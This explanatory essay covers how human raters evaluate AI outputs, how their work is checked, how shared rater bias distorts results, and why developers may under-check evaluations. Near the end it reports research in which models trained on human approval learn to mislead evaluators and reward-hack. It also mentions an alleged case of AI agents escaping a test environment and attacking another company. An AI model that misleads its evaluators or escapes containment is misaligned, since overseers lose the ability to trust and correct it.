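# Why AI developers may under-check human evaluation of their models

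## How do people evaluate AI outputs, and who checks their work?

Human evaluation means having people judge what an AI model produces. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer in free text, and most of what users ask has no answer key. For example, many different condolence letters could be good, and counting words won't show which are tactful. So developers, the companies that build these models, pay people to read the answers and judge them.

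Most people who evaluate AI outputs are raters, contractors who score or compare them. Raters usually work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for the developer. Mercor, a vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a newspaper report on the thousands of workers who rate and moderate Google's AI output through another vendor, GlobalLogic.

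### Forms of evaluation

A rater may judge one answer at a time, with a yes or no or a number on a scale, or may see two answers to the same request side by side and pick the better one. Researchers have not settled on one method. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in which people judged long machine-written texts. They found yes-or-no judgments in 26 per cent of the papers, side-by-side comparisons in 22 per cent, graded scales with options such as "strongly agree" in 22 per cent and plain numeric scores in 21 per cent. Numeric scores can be inconsistent because one rater's 5 may be another's 6. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem but don't show whether both answers were bad.

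Expert testers are experienced people, inside or outside the company, who try a model before launch and report whatever seems wrong. They can notice a fault that nobody thought to put on a rating form, but they usually submit only a handful of written impressions, which are hard to compare with a large table of scores. Adversarial testers, or "red teamers", try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions. If they succeed, they have found a real fault, but if they fail, the model may be sound or they may have run out of time.

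Users also judge outputs. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or choose between answers from two unnamed models on a public website. Developers get huge numbers of these judgments almost free. But the users aren't trained to evaluate answers, and the judgments come only from those who choose to give them.

### What the judgments are for

Developers use human judgments to train models, to decide launches and to support public claims.

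Training is the least visible of these uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the usual procedure. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If two answers have equal reward numbers, raters are predicted to be equally likely to pick either one. If answer A's number is one point higher, about 73 per cent of raters are predicted to pick it. The developer adjusts the reward numbers until these predictions fit raters' actual choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that earn high numbers. The chatbot therefore picks up habits that many raters share. If raters tend to prefer answers that flatter the user, the training rewards sycophancy, which is flattering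 or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Managers use ratings and testers' reports on a finished candidate to decide whether to release it. OpenAI had to make this decision in April 2025, when some of its expert testers had doubts about an update to its model GPT-4o. Public claims about a model come after this decision. According to the report that Casilli reproduces, Gemini 2.5 Pro was "touted to be better" than OpenAI's o3 based on a public leaderboard.

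An evaluation is a metric if people use it to report or improve a number, and a control if a bad result can stop or change a launch. Which one it is depends more on what the company does with a bad result than on the kind of question it asked. Suppose raters score 400 answers from a company's tutoring assistant for honesty about its own mistakes, and the average is 5.3 out of 7. In March, the company puts the score in its monthly report next to a target of 5.5 and releases the assistant to the public on the planned date. The score is a metric at this point, because someone may have to explain a low score but it doesn't delay the release. By June, the company has adopted a rule that no product goes to schools with a score under 5.5. The sales team now wants to offer the same assistant to schools, and the same 5.3 blocks the sale, which makes it a control. If the score had been half a point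 too high, the error would have made the March report look better, but in June it would have put the assistant into classrooms.

### One task in Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) gave an unusually close view of how raters work. The article, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, drew on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and real prompts. Under Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT for OpenAI to improve the chatbot's answers.

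Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for help writing to a landlord about a broken boiler. (The request is invented; 404 Media quoted no real ones.) The contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and reads the conversation. The dashboard doesn't show the username, but it sometimes shows a summary of what the user has asked about before, above the prompt. The contractor first writes down what the user seems to have wanted, such as a firm letter that keeps relations friendly. This sets the standard for the rest of the evaluation, since a contractor who thought the user wanted legal advice would mark the same letter lower.

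The contractor then critiques several answers that ChatGPT generated to the same request and rates each from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. OpenAI wants less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. It also wants ChatGPT to stop claiming to have a human life, so "I found some information" is acceptable but "as a chef, I like to..." is not. If the conversation contains personal information or raises a safety concern, the contractor escalates the task.

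Contractors pay little attention to factual accuracy. One guide asks for "helpful and accurate assistance", but Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that contractors flag only obvious mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably check accuracy, which is plausible, but nobody has documented those teams. Within Project Lily, a warm and well-organised letter could score a six even if it gave the landlord the wrong legal deadline.

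One contractor said the work paid more than $50 an hour and described it as "very rote". The contractor also complained that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. This is one worker's account, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for each revision. But if the rule on warmth changes midweek, a score of five given before the change measures something different from a five given after it, and averaging them hides the difference.

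### Checks on raters

Raters can make mistakes even when they mean no harm. Liu and colleagues say that exhaustion and lack of expertise are common causes, and that people who aren't monitored drift towards answering at random to save effort. They cite earlier work that found noise in more than 20 per cent of the preference labels in many datasets. The people who run evaluations have several ways to catch such errors, but each method misses some kinds of error.

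**Qualification tests** keep out people who lack the skill. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, raters completed a tutorial and then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) used a stricter test for raters who sorted comments about Bangladesh's July uprising by sentiment. Candidates needed an agreement score of at least 0.65, and all 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that commercial vendors use an AI avatar to interview applicants, and that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of them. Such an interview tests applicants' knowledge and fluency but doesn't directly test their ratings. Entry tests also can't detect fatigue that sets in weeks later.

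**Written guidelines** address a different problem, which is that conscientious raters sometimes understand the question differently from everyone else. For example, without a rule for whether a correct but curt answer should get a four or a six, each rater makes up their own.

**Planted items** are tasks with known answers that organisers mix unmarked into the ordinary work to catch inattention as it happens. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a planted item needs a nearly certain answer and must look like every other task. They tested the second point on 90 raters, using some planted items that were ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear winner and others that were blunt instructions such as "Please select the first option". With the disguised items, there was a wider gap in accuracy on the rest of the work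 between raters who passed every planted item and those who missed one. They recommend a few tens of planted items, up to about a hundred, because raters can learn to spot a small set. The Bangladesh project planted them at a rate of 2 per cent, so a rater would have had to label 1,000 comments to meet about 20. Raters who fell below the threshold stopped, retrained and qualified again. Because planted items need nearly certain answers, they are much better evidence of whether a rater is paying attention than of how the rater handles close calls.

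Repeat ratings help check raters when the choice between two answers is close. The organisers give a rater the same item twice and see whether the rater makes the same choice. This can work where comparison with an expert fails. Suppose 60 per cent of people would prefer answer A and 40 per cent answer B. A careful rater and a careful expert, each with an honest preference, will agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. A rater who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50 per cent of the time, so the comparison barely distinguishes the two raters. On a second showing, though, a careful rater with a settled preference will mostly choose the same answer again, while the coin-tosser will do so only half the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes self-consistency monitoring for this reason. Such monitoring will not catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that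 rater is consistent.

**Adjudication** settles disagreements between raters and so corrects individual mistakes. In the Bangladesh project, two people labelled each comment independently. If they differed, a senior validator decided, and a small panel took the hardest cases. Only about 30 per cent of the papers that Mei and colleagues read report any method for resolving disagreements, and the most common is majority vote, which takes less work. Because adjudication begins only when raters differ, it misses errors that both raters make.

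**Expert audits** can find errors that raters share, because a specialist rechecks work that nobody has disputed. Specialists are expensive, so it makes sense to direct them to the work most likely to contain errors. After every batch, *Help Me Write a Story* computed each rater's agreement with others and time spent per story, then graded the outliers by hand. It threw out the work of raters who failed and had other people redo about 360 responses.

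**The right to skip a task** keeps bad guesses out of the data, because a rater who can't tell whether medical advice is sound doesn't have to rate it. Project Lily's contractors have something close to this right, since they can choose their tasks from the dashboard. But raters may leave the hard tasks for somebody else.

### Agreement and its limits

Several of these checks depend on agreement, the rate at which raters give the same judgment on the same item. The raw percentage misleads, for a reason that the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out in the 1960s. As McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts, Cohen observed that people who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. His statistic, Cohen's kappa, takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

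κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each picks answer A, shown on the left of the screen, half the time, the chance that both pick A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that both pick B is the same, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each instead picks A 80 per cent of the time and they still agree on 80 pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

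| Out of 100 pairs | Each picks A 50% of the time | Each picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 70 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 10 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50 | 68 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | about 0.38 |

The second pair of raters may simply both prefer the left-hand side. Of the 30 cases where at least one of them chose B, both chose it in only 10.

Gaps this large occur in practice. When Mei and colleagues compared their helpers' answers with the lead researchers', they found 81 per cent agreement on yes-or-no questions but a kappa of only 0.51. On multiple-choice questions, raw agreement was lower, at 69 per cent, but kappa was 0.52, because chance agreement is less likely when there are more options. No single threshold for kappa suits every purpose, and the usual labels, such as "moderate" for 0.5, are conventions.

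Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the ratings are right. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a tutorial for medical researchers, covers how closely raters agree, "not whether the raters give correct ratings". Two contractors who both miss the false deadline in the landlord letter agree completely. Guidelines can make this worse. If they tell raters to reward a confident tone, careful raters will agree more closely, including on confident answers that are false. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because attentive people differ on questions of taste.

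### Who does the checking

In the commercial trade, vendors and other contractors do much of the checking. Mercor makes its workers install time-tracking software, which, according to Mint, confirms that they are working during the hours they bill. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom are assigned to review the others' work and catch those who let an AI do it. The 2025 study of planted items, which has a co-author at Meta, described quality control as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks. The leaked documents show more supervision than that, but they describe efforts to catch cheating in the most detail, and raters who work their hours and don't cheat can still make wrong judgments.

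Published research is easier to inspect, but it often omits how ratings were checked. Only 22 per cent of the papers that Mei and colleagues read report any procedure for ensuring the quality of ratings, and about half include the raters' guidelines. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers described how raters were trained for fewer than one task in five. Studies that evaluate models were less likely to document their checks than studies that build datasets, although a paper's main claim often depends on its model evaluation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that researchers may have carried out checks they did not report.

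Developers disclose even less. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI companies on openness, gives OpenAI zero for disclosing where its new human-generated data comes from. An outsider cannot tell from the report which firms supplied the people, let alone how anyone tested their judgment.

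## How far can weak checking distort a result?

How much weak checking distorts a result depends on the kind of mistake it misses. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out, and the company can make up for them by buying more ratings. But if raters share a bias, their mistakes all shift the result in the same direction, and more ratings only make the wrong result look more certain.

### Random error

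Suppose a company compares two models, A and B, by showing raters one answer from each and asking which is better. Model A truly gives the better answer on a share w of prompts, and each rater picks the better answer with probability a. A rater can vote for A either by judging correctly when A is better or by judging wrongly when B is better, so A's expected share of the votes is

aw + (1 − a)(1 − w).

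If model A is better than model B on 60 per cent of prompts and raters pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, A gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, or 56 per cent of the votes. A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6.

A smaller lead takes more ratings to confirm. With n ratings, each on a different prompt, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1/√n. The margin is 10 points at 100 ratings and 6 points at about 278, so the company needs about 2.8 times as many ratings for the same confidence. In general, the lead is multiplied by 2a − 1, and the number of ratings needed is multiplied by 1/(2a − 1)². If the company stops at 100 ratings, the chance that B comes out ahead rises from about 2 per cent to about 10 per cent.

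An accuracy of 80 per cent is realistic even for specialists. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on tasks from real occupations, experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work. They agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts erred independently, each expert would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. OpenAI would then need about 2.4 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect judges. Each comparison took over an hour, so 100 hours of grading would become about 240. Some of the disagreement may have come from differences in taste, though, in which case the experts were more accurate than this estimate.

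A company can also reduce random error by having three raters judge every pair and taking the majority verdict. If each rater is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two raters misjudge the same pair. A company that knows its raters' accuracy can also use the formula to recover the true 60 per cent from the observed 56. Estimating that accuracy from planted items probably gives too high a figure, because planted items are easier to judge than most.

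### Shared bias

Now suppose that raters judge 70 per cent of pairs perfectly but simply pick the longer answer in the other 30 per cent. Model A's answer is longer in 80 per cent of pairs, and length has nothing to do with quality. If A is truly better on only 45 per cent of prompts, its share of the votes is

0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.555.

Model A is worse than its rival but wins 55.5 per cent of the comparisons. In general, suppose raters simply pick the longer answer in a share b of pairs. If A's answer is longer in a share l of those pairs, and A wins a share w of the rest, its overall win rate is (1 − b)w + bl. With w and l unchanged from the example, A wins more than half the comparisons once raters go by length in more than one pair in seven.

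The table gives the range in which A's score would usually fall.

| Number of ratings | Random error (A truly better on 60%) | Shared bias (A truly better on 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.0–66.0% | 45.5–65.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.8–59.2% | 52.3–58.7% |
| 10,000 | 55.0–57.0% | 54.5–56.5% |

The two columns are almost the same, so nobody could tell from the scores which company has picked the better model. With 100 ratings, a careful analyst at either company would hesitate, but with 10,000, both companies would have strong statistical evidence, one of them for the wrong model. Majority voting doesn't help if raters all judge by length on the same pairs. A company needs information about the bias itself, which it could get by looking separately at pairs of equal length or by planting items in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

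### What raters miss

Most experiments on rater bias come from academic research, so they are more reliable evidence of how people go wrong than of how often a developer's own raters do.

The best-known one is now three years old. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to answer assertively, or cautiously, or gave no direction on tone. Raters recruited online marked each answer for errors, and their instructions told them to look facts up. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

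| Tone of the answer | Found by raters | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No direction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most. A company that used these ratings to choose among the three versions would have picked the least accurate one.

Ordinary checks would not have caught this. In a companion experiment with the same kind of raters, Hosking and colleagues planted answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97 per cent of the time. Raters also agreed fairly well on factual errors, at 0.64 after correction for chance. They were paying attention and still missed most of the errors. When a separate group gave each answer an overall score, a factual error lowered it much less than a refusal did, so a developer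 that collects only overall scores would see even less of the problem.

The percentages are rough. The researchers had a hypothesis to test, and they had at most about 60 answers for each version of the instructions. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which sells language models, but this was a research experiment, not one of Cohere's launch evaluations.

Evidence on other surface features is more mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a preference dataset that developers of open models often use for training. When only one answer had lists, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. That could be bias, or the answers with lists could have been better. To find out which, the researchers had an AI model rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery,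 and asked three people to judge each pair. Across all the features, people slightly preferred the version without the added feature, though lists seem to have been an exception. The length bias in the worked example is therefore possible, but a company can't know whether its raters have it without testing them.

Some biases matter only for certain decisions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd raters with trained experts on four datasets of supportive messages. The two groups had low agreement (median kappa 0.33), and the crowd was consistently more generous. If raters are equally generous to every model, their ranking of the models doesn't change, but they could still raise a model's score above a fixed pass mark, such as the one for the tutoring assistant.

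Asking people whether they are experts is a poor way to find better raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people could tell whether "they" meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5 per cent of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0 per cent of the time. Local students, who were not native speakers, reached 80.8 per cent. The paper suggests that the recruitment site had explained "expertise" badly. This was a language task and not a rating of AI answers, but if the same accuracies applied to the comparison of models A and B, a result that took 100 perfect ratings would take about 260 from the students and about 690 from the crowdworkers.

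### Errors in the data that developers collect

Anthropic's large public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, gives outsiders a rare look at ratings that a developer collected. In a Google study, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the dataset with AI models instead of human experts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each pair of answers with a similar pair whose label seemed to conflict with it, then decided which label was wrong. It judged 14.9 per cent of randomly sampled training labels and 18.4 per cent of randomly sampled test labels to be wrong. In some of the records it faulted, raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

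These rates depend heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues gave the test pairs to two more models, from Anthropic and Meta, all three models agreed on only 48 per cent of the pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated noise in the same Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, at 39 per cent, and in other public datasets at about 1 to 48 per cent. The true error rate in HH-RLHF is therefore unknown, though neither estimate is small.

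In a test set, a wrong label penalises a model for choosing the better answer, but in training data the effect may be milder. Song and colleagues reversed or deleted about 3,900 faulty training records and trained a model from scratch on the result. Its accuracy on the original test set rose only from 68.45 to 68.96 per cent. The gain may be small because many of the errors were random and cancelled out. But if 14.9 per cent of labels are wrong, the training set contains about 24,000 errors, and the researchers fixed only about a sixth of them.

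Errors that look random may also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people asked for a judgment often give one even when they have no settled view. In two academic datasets, they found that inconsistent ratings were biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would reverse some close votes, so bias may not explain all of these reversals. Still, the finding weakens the case for collecting more ratings to compensate for careless ones.

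Ghafouri and colleagues add that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, a difference that repeat ratings can't detect.

Training can make raters' mistakes more common, because a model that learns to win approval may learn to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to satisfy a stand-in for human approval. People then judged answers from before and after the training, under a time limit and without knowing which were which. On programming tasks, approval rose by 14.3 points although the programs were barely more correct, and evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On reading questions with two possible answers, one version of the training raised the error rate from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent. That is worse than random guessing, and when evaluators are wrong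 more often than right, a majority vote makes the verdict worse. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but the study used small research models and didn't test a launch evaluation.

### Repeating published evaluations

Repeating an evaluation with new raters shows how much of the result was luck. ReproHum, an academic project, set out to do this for published human evaluations of language systems. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that of the 116 suitable papers the team picked out, fewer than 5 per cent gave enough public information for anyone to repeat the work. The team wrote to every paper's authors, and 39 per cent replied. It eventually chose six experiments and found flaws in five.

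*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* reports that the team found flaws in at least one experiment from every paper it had selected. Some researchers had loaded the wrong outputs for raters to judge, some had excluded participants without a fixed rule, and some had published numbers that didn't match their data. Because the researchers made these mistakes themselves, even perfect checks on raters would have missed them.

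The repeats that went ahead had very uneven results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports new repeats of experiments from six papers. For three of these papers, every repeat ranked the systems in the same order as the original. In one of the three, raters chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to a sentence. The top system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repeats.

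When an experiment on scientific definitions was repeated, the results matched much less closely. Two raters checked definitions from three systems for factual errors. The share of definitions with errors was 16, 33 and 67 per cent in the original and 57, 51 and 54 per cent in the repeat, so the system that had ranked first ranked last. In another experiment, on rewritten sentences, the system that scored highest of six in the original scored lowest in the repeat.

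Like close agreement between raters, a successful repeat doesn't rule out a shared bias.

Belz and colleagues reviewed three years of repeated evaluations and found that results tended to be more reproducible with more raters, fewer response options and side-by-side comparisons. All of the evaluations were academic. One experiment was a clear exception to the tendency for more raters to help. It asked people to count the contradicted facts in a text, and its results varied widely even with more than 130 raters each time.

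## Why might a developer check its evaluations too little?

Checking for mistakes that raters share doesn't cost much. Hosking and colleagues found the mistakes raters share when judging assertive answers by checking 300 answers themselves. A developer could pay experts $20 an answer to check the same number, for a total of $6,000. It may still choose not to, because it would pay for the check while other people would get much of the benefit.

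A developer checks its evaluations too little if more checking would be worthwhile after counting everyone's costs, including its users'. Some errors will always remain, since finding the last few can cost more than leaving them in.

### Who pays for a check and who gains

Suppose a check costs c and has a chance p of turning up a serious fault before launch. Fixing the fault delays the launch, which costs the developer D. If the developer releases the model with the fault, it loses L in refunds, repairs and departing customers, and users suffer harm worth H. From the developer's point of view, the check pays for itself if

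p(L − D) > c.

Counting users as well, it is worthwhile if

p(L + H − D) > c.

Say the check costs $100,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of turning up a fault. A delay would cost the developer $4 million, the fault would cost it $5 million, and users would suffer $10 million of harm. The developer's expected gain is 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000, which is half the price of the check. Counting users, the expected gain is 0.05 × $11 million = $550,000, more than five times the price. (These figures are invented, and they leave out any users who would lose by waiting for a better model.)

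If a developer would lose more from a delay than from the fault, it gains nothing from even a free check, because it would launch the model whatever the result.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the California Attorney General similarly argues that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The case concerns AI agents that got out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. It isn't about raters, and its claims are unproven.

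Customers might pay extra for a carefully checked model if they could recognise one. But a careful developer and a careless one can publish the same score with the same margin of error, so the careful one earns nothing extra for its checks. Stanford gave OpenAI a zero for disclosing the sources of its human-generated data, which shows how little information customers have. Legal powers may not produce much more. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas about the agents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

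Managers inside the company have a milder version of the same problem. They can see that a model launched on time, or that its win rate rose from 52 to 55 per cent, but they can't easily see whether anyone checked those figures. If they promote people for what they can see, they will favour launches and scores. Developers rarely publish how they decide bonuses and promotions, so this is an inference from how companies usually work and the least documented part of the argument.

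The team that orders a check also has to deal with any problems it finds. If experts find that raters have been approving letters that state false legal deadlines, the team must rewrite the guidelines, retrain the raters and throw out ratings it has already paid for. It must also tell the launch manager that last week's number was wrong. Even a conscientious team can therefore find good reasons to leave the check until after the launch.

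### Two ways to spend $100,000

Suppose an evaluation lead has $100,000 to find out how often people prefer a new model to the old one. An ordinary rating costs $5 and an expert re-rating costs $20. By the experts' standard the two models are equally good, so the true figure is 50 per cent. Ordinary raters, however, share a bias that adds 5 percentage points to the new model's score.

Under Plan A, the lead buys 20,000 ordinary ratings and reports that the new model wins 55 per cent of comparisons, plus or minus 0.7 points. The margin covers only random error, so readers can't detect the bias from the report.

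Under Plan B, the lead buys 12,000 ratings for $60,000 and spends the other $40,000 on having experts re-rate a random 2,000 of them. The experts disagree with the raters on 400 of these, or 20 per cent. In 250 cases, the rater chose the new model and the expert chose the old one. In the other 150, the rater chose the old model and the expert chose the new one. The raters have therefore given the new model 100 wins too many in 2,000, or 5 percentage points. The lead subtracts these 5 points from the new model's 55 per cent win rate and reports 50 per cent.

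Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, a study mostly by Google researchers, give a formula for the random error in this kind of correction. If the lead buys N cheap ratings, experts re-rate a share π of them and disagree on a share d, and the expert ratings have variance V, the variance of the corrected result is

(V − d + d/π) / N.

For an even split between two models, V is 0.25. If d is 0.20 and π is 1/6, the variance is 1.25 / 12,000, so the margin is about 2 points.

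| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Expert re-ratings | none | 2,000 |
| Reported result | 55% ± 0.7 | 50% ± 2.0 |
| Usual distance from the true figure | about 5 points | under 2 points |

Plan A looks almost three times as precise, and its result is also good news. A manager who sees only the reported results will think the lead who chose Plan A did the better job.

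Plan A would usually be more accurate if the shared bias were smaller than about one point, because the random error in Plan B's correction would then distort the result more than the bias. But the lead can't know how large the bias is without checking some ratings. Having experts re-rate 500 items would cost $10,000 and measure the bias to within about 4 points, which would usually be enough to notice a bias of 5. The remaining $90,000 would still buy 18,000 ratings, and the margin for random error would still round to 0.7, so a small check would barely reduce the apparent precision.

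Plan B isn't the best use of the money either. The lead could skip ordinary raters and buy 5,000 expert ratings, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. By Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula, a mix of ordinary and expert ratings gives a smaller margin than experts alone at these prices only if the two groups disagree on fewer than about 9 per cent of items. If they disagreed on 5 per cent, the best mix would be 10,000 ordinary ratings and 2,500 expert re-ratings, with a margin of about 1.2 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that experts help more when they focus on the items that ordinary raters are most likely to get wrong. All these calculations treat the expert's answer as the right one, so they can't correct a bias that experts share.

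### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied the evaluation lead's problem in other kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone for several tasks when it can measure only some of them. Their main result is that a strong reward for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared this would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

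In their simplest model, a worker divides limited attention between two tasks that are equally tiring per hour. The worker doesn't mind working up to a point, even without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the worker therefore has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus, however small, for the task it can measure, the worker spends every hour on that task because only that task earns extra money. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus.

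Real employees are less extreme, because many take pride in careful work and because most jobs don't allow people to swap hours so freely. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general version for such cases. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is what that hour is worth to the employer, B₂ is what an hour of unmeasured work is worth, and k is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces.

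Suppose an hour spent producing ratings is worth $100 to a developer, an hour spent checking them is worth $150, and each extra hour of production displaces half an hour of checking. The best bonus for production is then 100 − 0.5 × 150 = $25 an hour. If checking were worth $200 an hour, the best bonus would be zero. If the two tasks helped each other, the developer should pay a larger bonus, since rewarding production would also lead to more checking.

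Companies in other industries seem to understand the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics manufacturers tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants, who could have chased short-term sales at the expense of the company's long-term assets, typically had no explicit bonus.

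The model predicts that a sensible employer who values checking will keep the rewards for launches small or give checking to separate people. It doesn't predict that every employer will neglect unmeasured work, which complicates the case against AI developers. A developer that takes neither step may have misjudged how much checking matters, or it may be responding to rewards it doesn't control. Even if a manager pays an evaluation lead a fixed salary, the company's own money still comes from investors and customers, who will keep paying for new models and high scores.

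### Goodhart's law

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) states Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper lists examples from schools, health care and policing. One explanation, from the multitask model, is that people shift effort to the measure from whatever it leaves out.

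The tutoring assistant described earlier scored 5.3 for honesty, but the company wanted 5.5. The team can make the assistant more honest, which may take months, or it can replace its expert raters with crowd raters. In the study of supportive messages, crowd raters were consistently more generous than experts. If they are as generous about honesty, the score may reach 5.5 within a week with no change in the assistant. This can happen without anyone cheating, because crowd raters are cheaper and a team with a target to meet has little reason to ask why its score went up.

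### The multitask model applied to AI

Haupt and colleagues treat the developer as the worker and a public benchmark as its pay. In the simplest case, with a single test item, they find that the weight the benchmark should give the item is

w × x / (x + rs),

where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the developer can improve on it, s is how noisy the score is, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. If x and rs are equal, the item should get half the weight its value would suggest. Noise reduces the weight because a developer will hesitate to invest in something that may not show up in its score. By the same reasoning, even a well-designed public score would give little weight to careful checking if outsiders could measure it only roughly.

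The researchers then estimated the cheapest way for a developer to improve on each item in a standard set of tests. For half the items, it was training on example answers, and for only 14 per cent it was further general training on large amounts of text. Giving every item equal weight would therefore steer developers towards whatever example answers can teach. The researchers used small research models, and they estimated what developers have an incentive to do, which may differ from what developers actually do.

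Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the AI model as the worker and training as its pay. Any evaluation covers only some of the qualities the developer cares about. Wang and Huang prove that, under a few assumptions, training will lead a model to put too little effort into the qualities the evaluation misses.

Suppose a chatbot's warmth and accuracy matter equally, but raters judge only warmth. Half of the chatbot's behaviour follows the ratings and half follows what the developer wants. In Wang and Huang's model, warmth then has a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, 80 per cent of the chatbot's effort goes into warmth and 20 per cent into accuracy, when an even split would be best. Accuracy ends up about 37 per cent lower than it should be. The proof establishes the direction of the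 effect, but its size depends on numbers like these, which I chose for the example, so the result is a poor guide to how inaccurate any real chatbot is.

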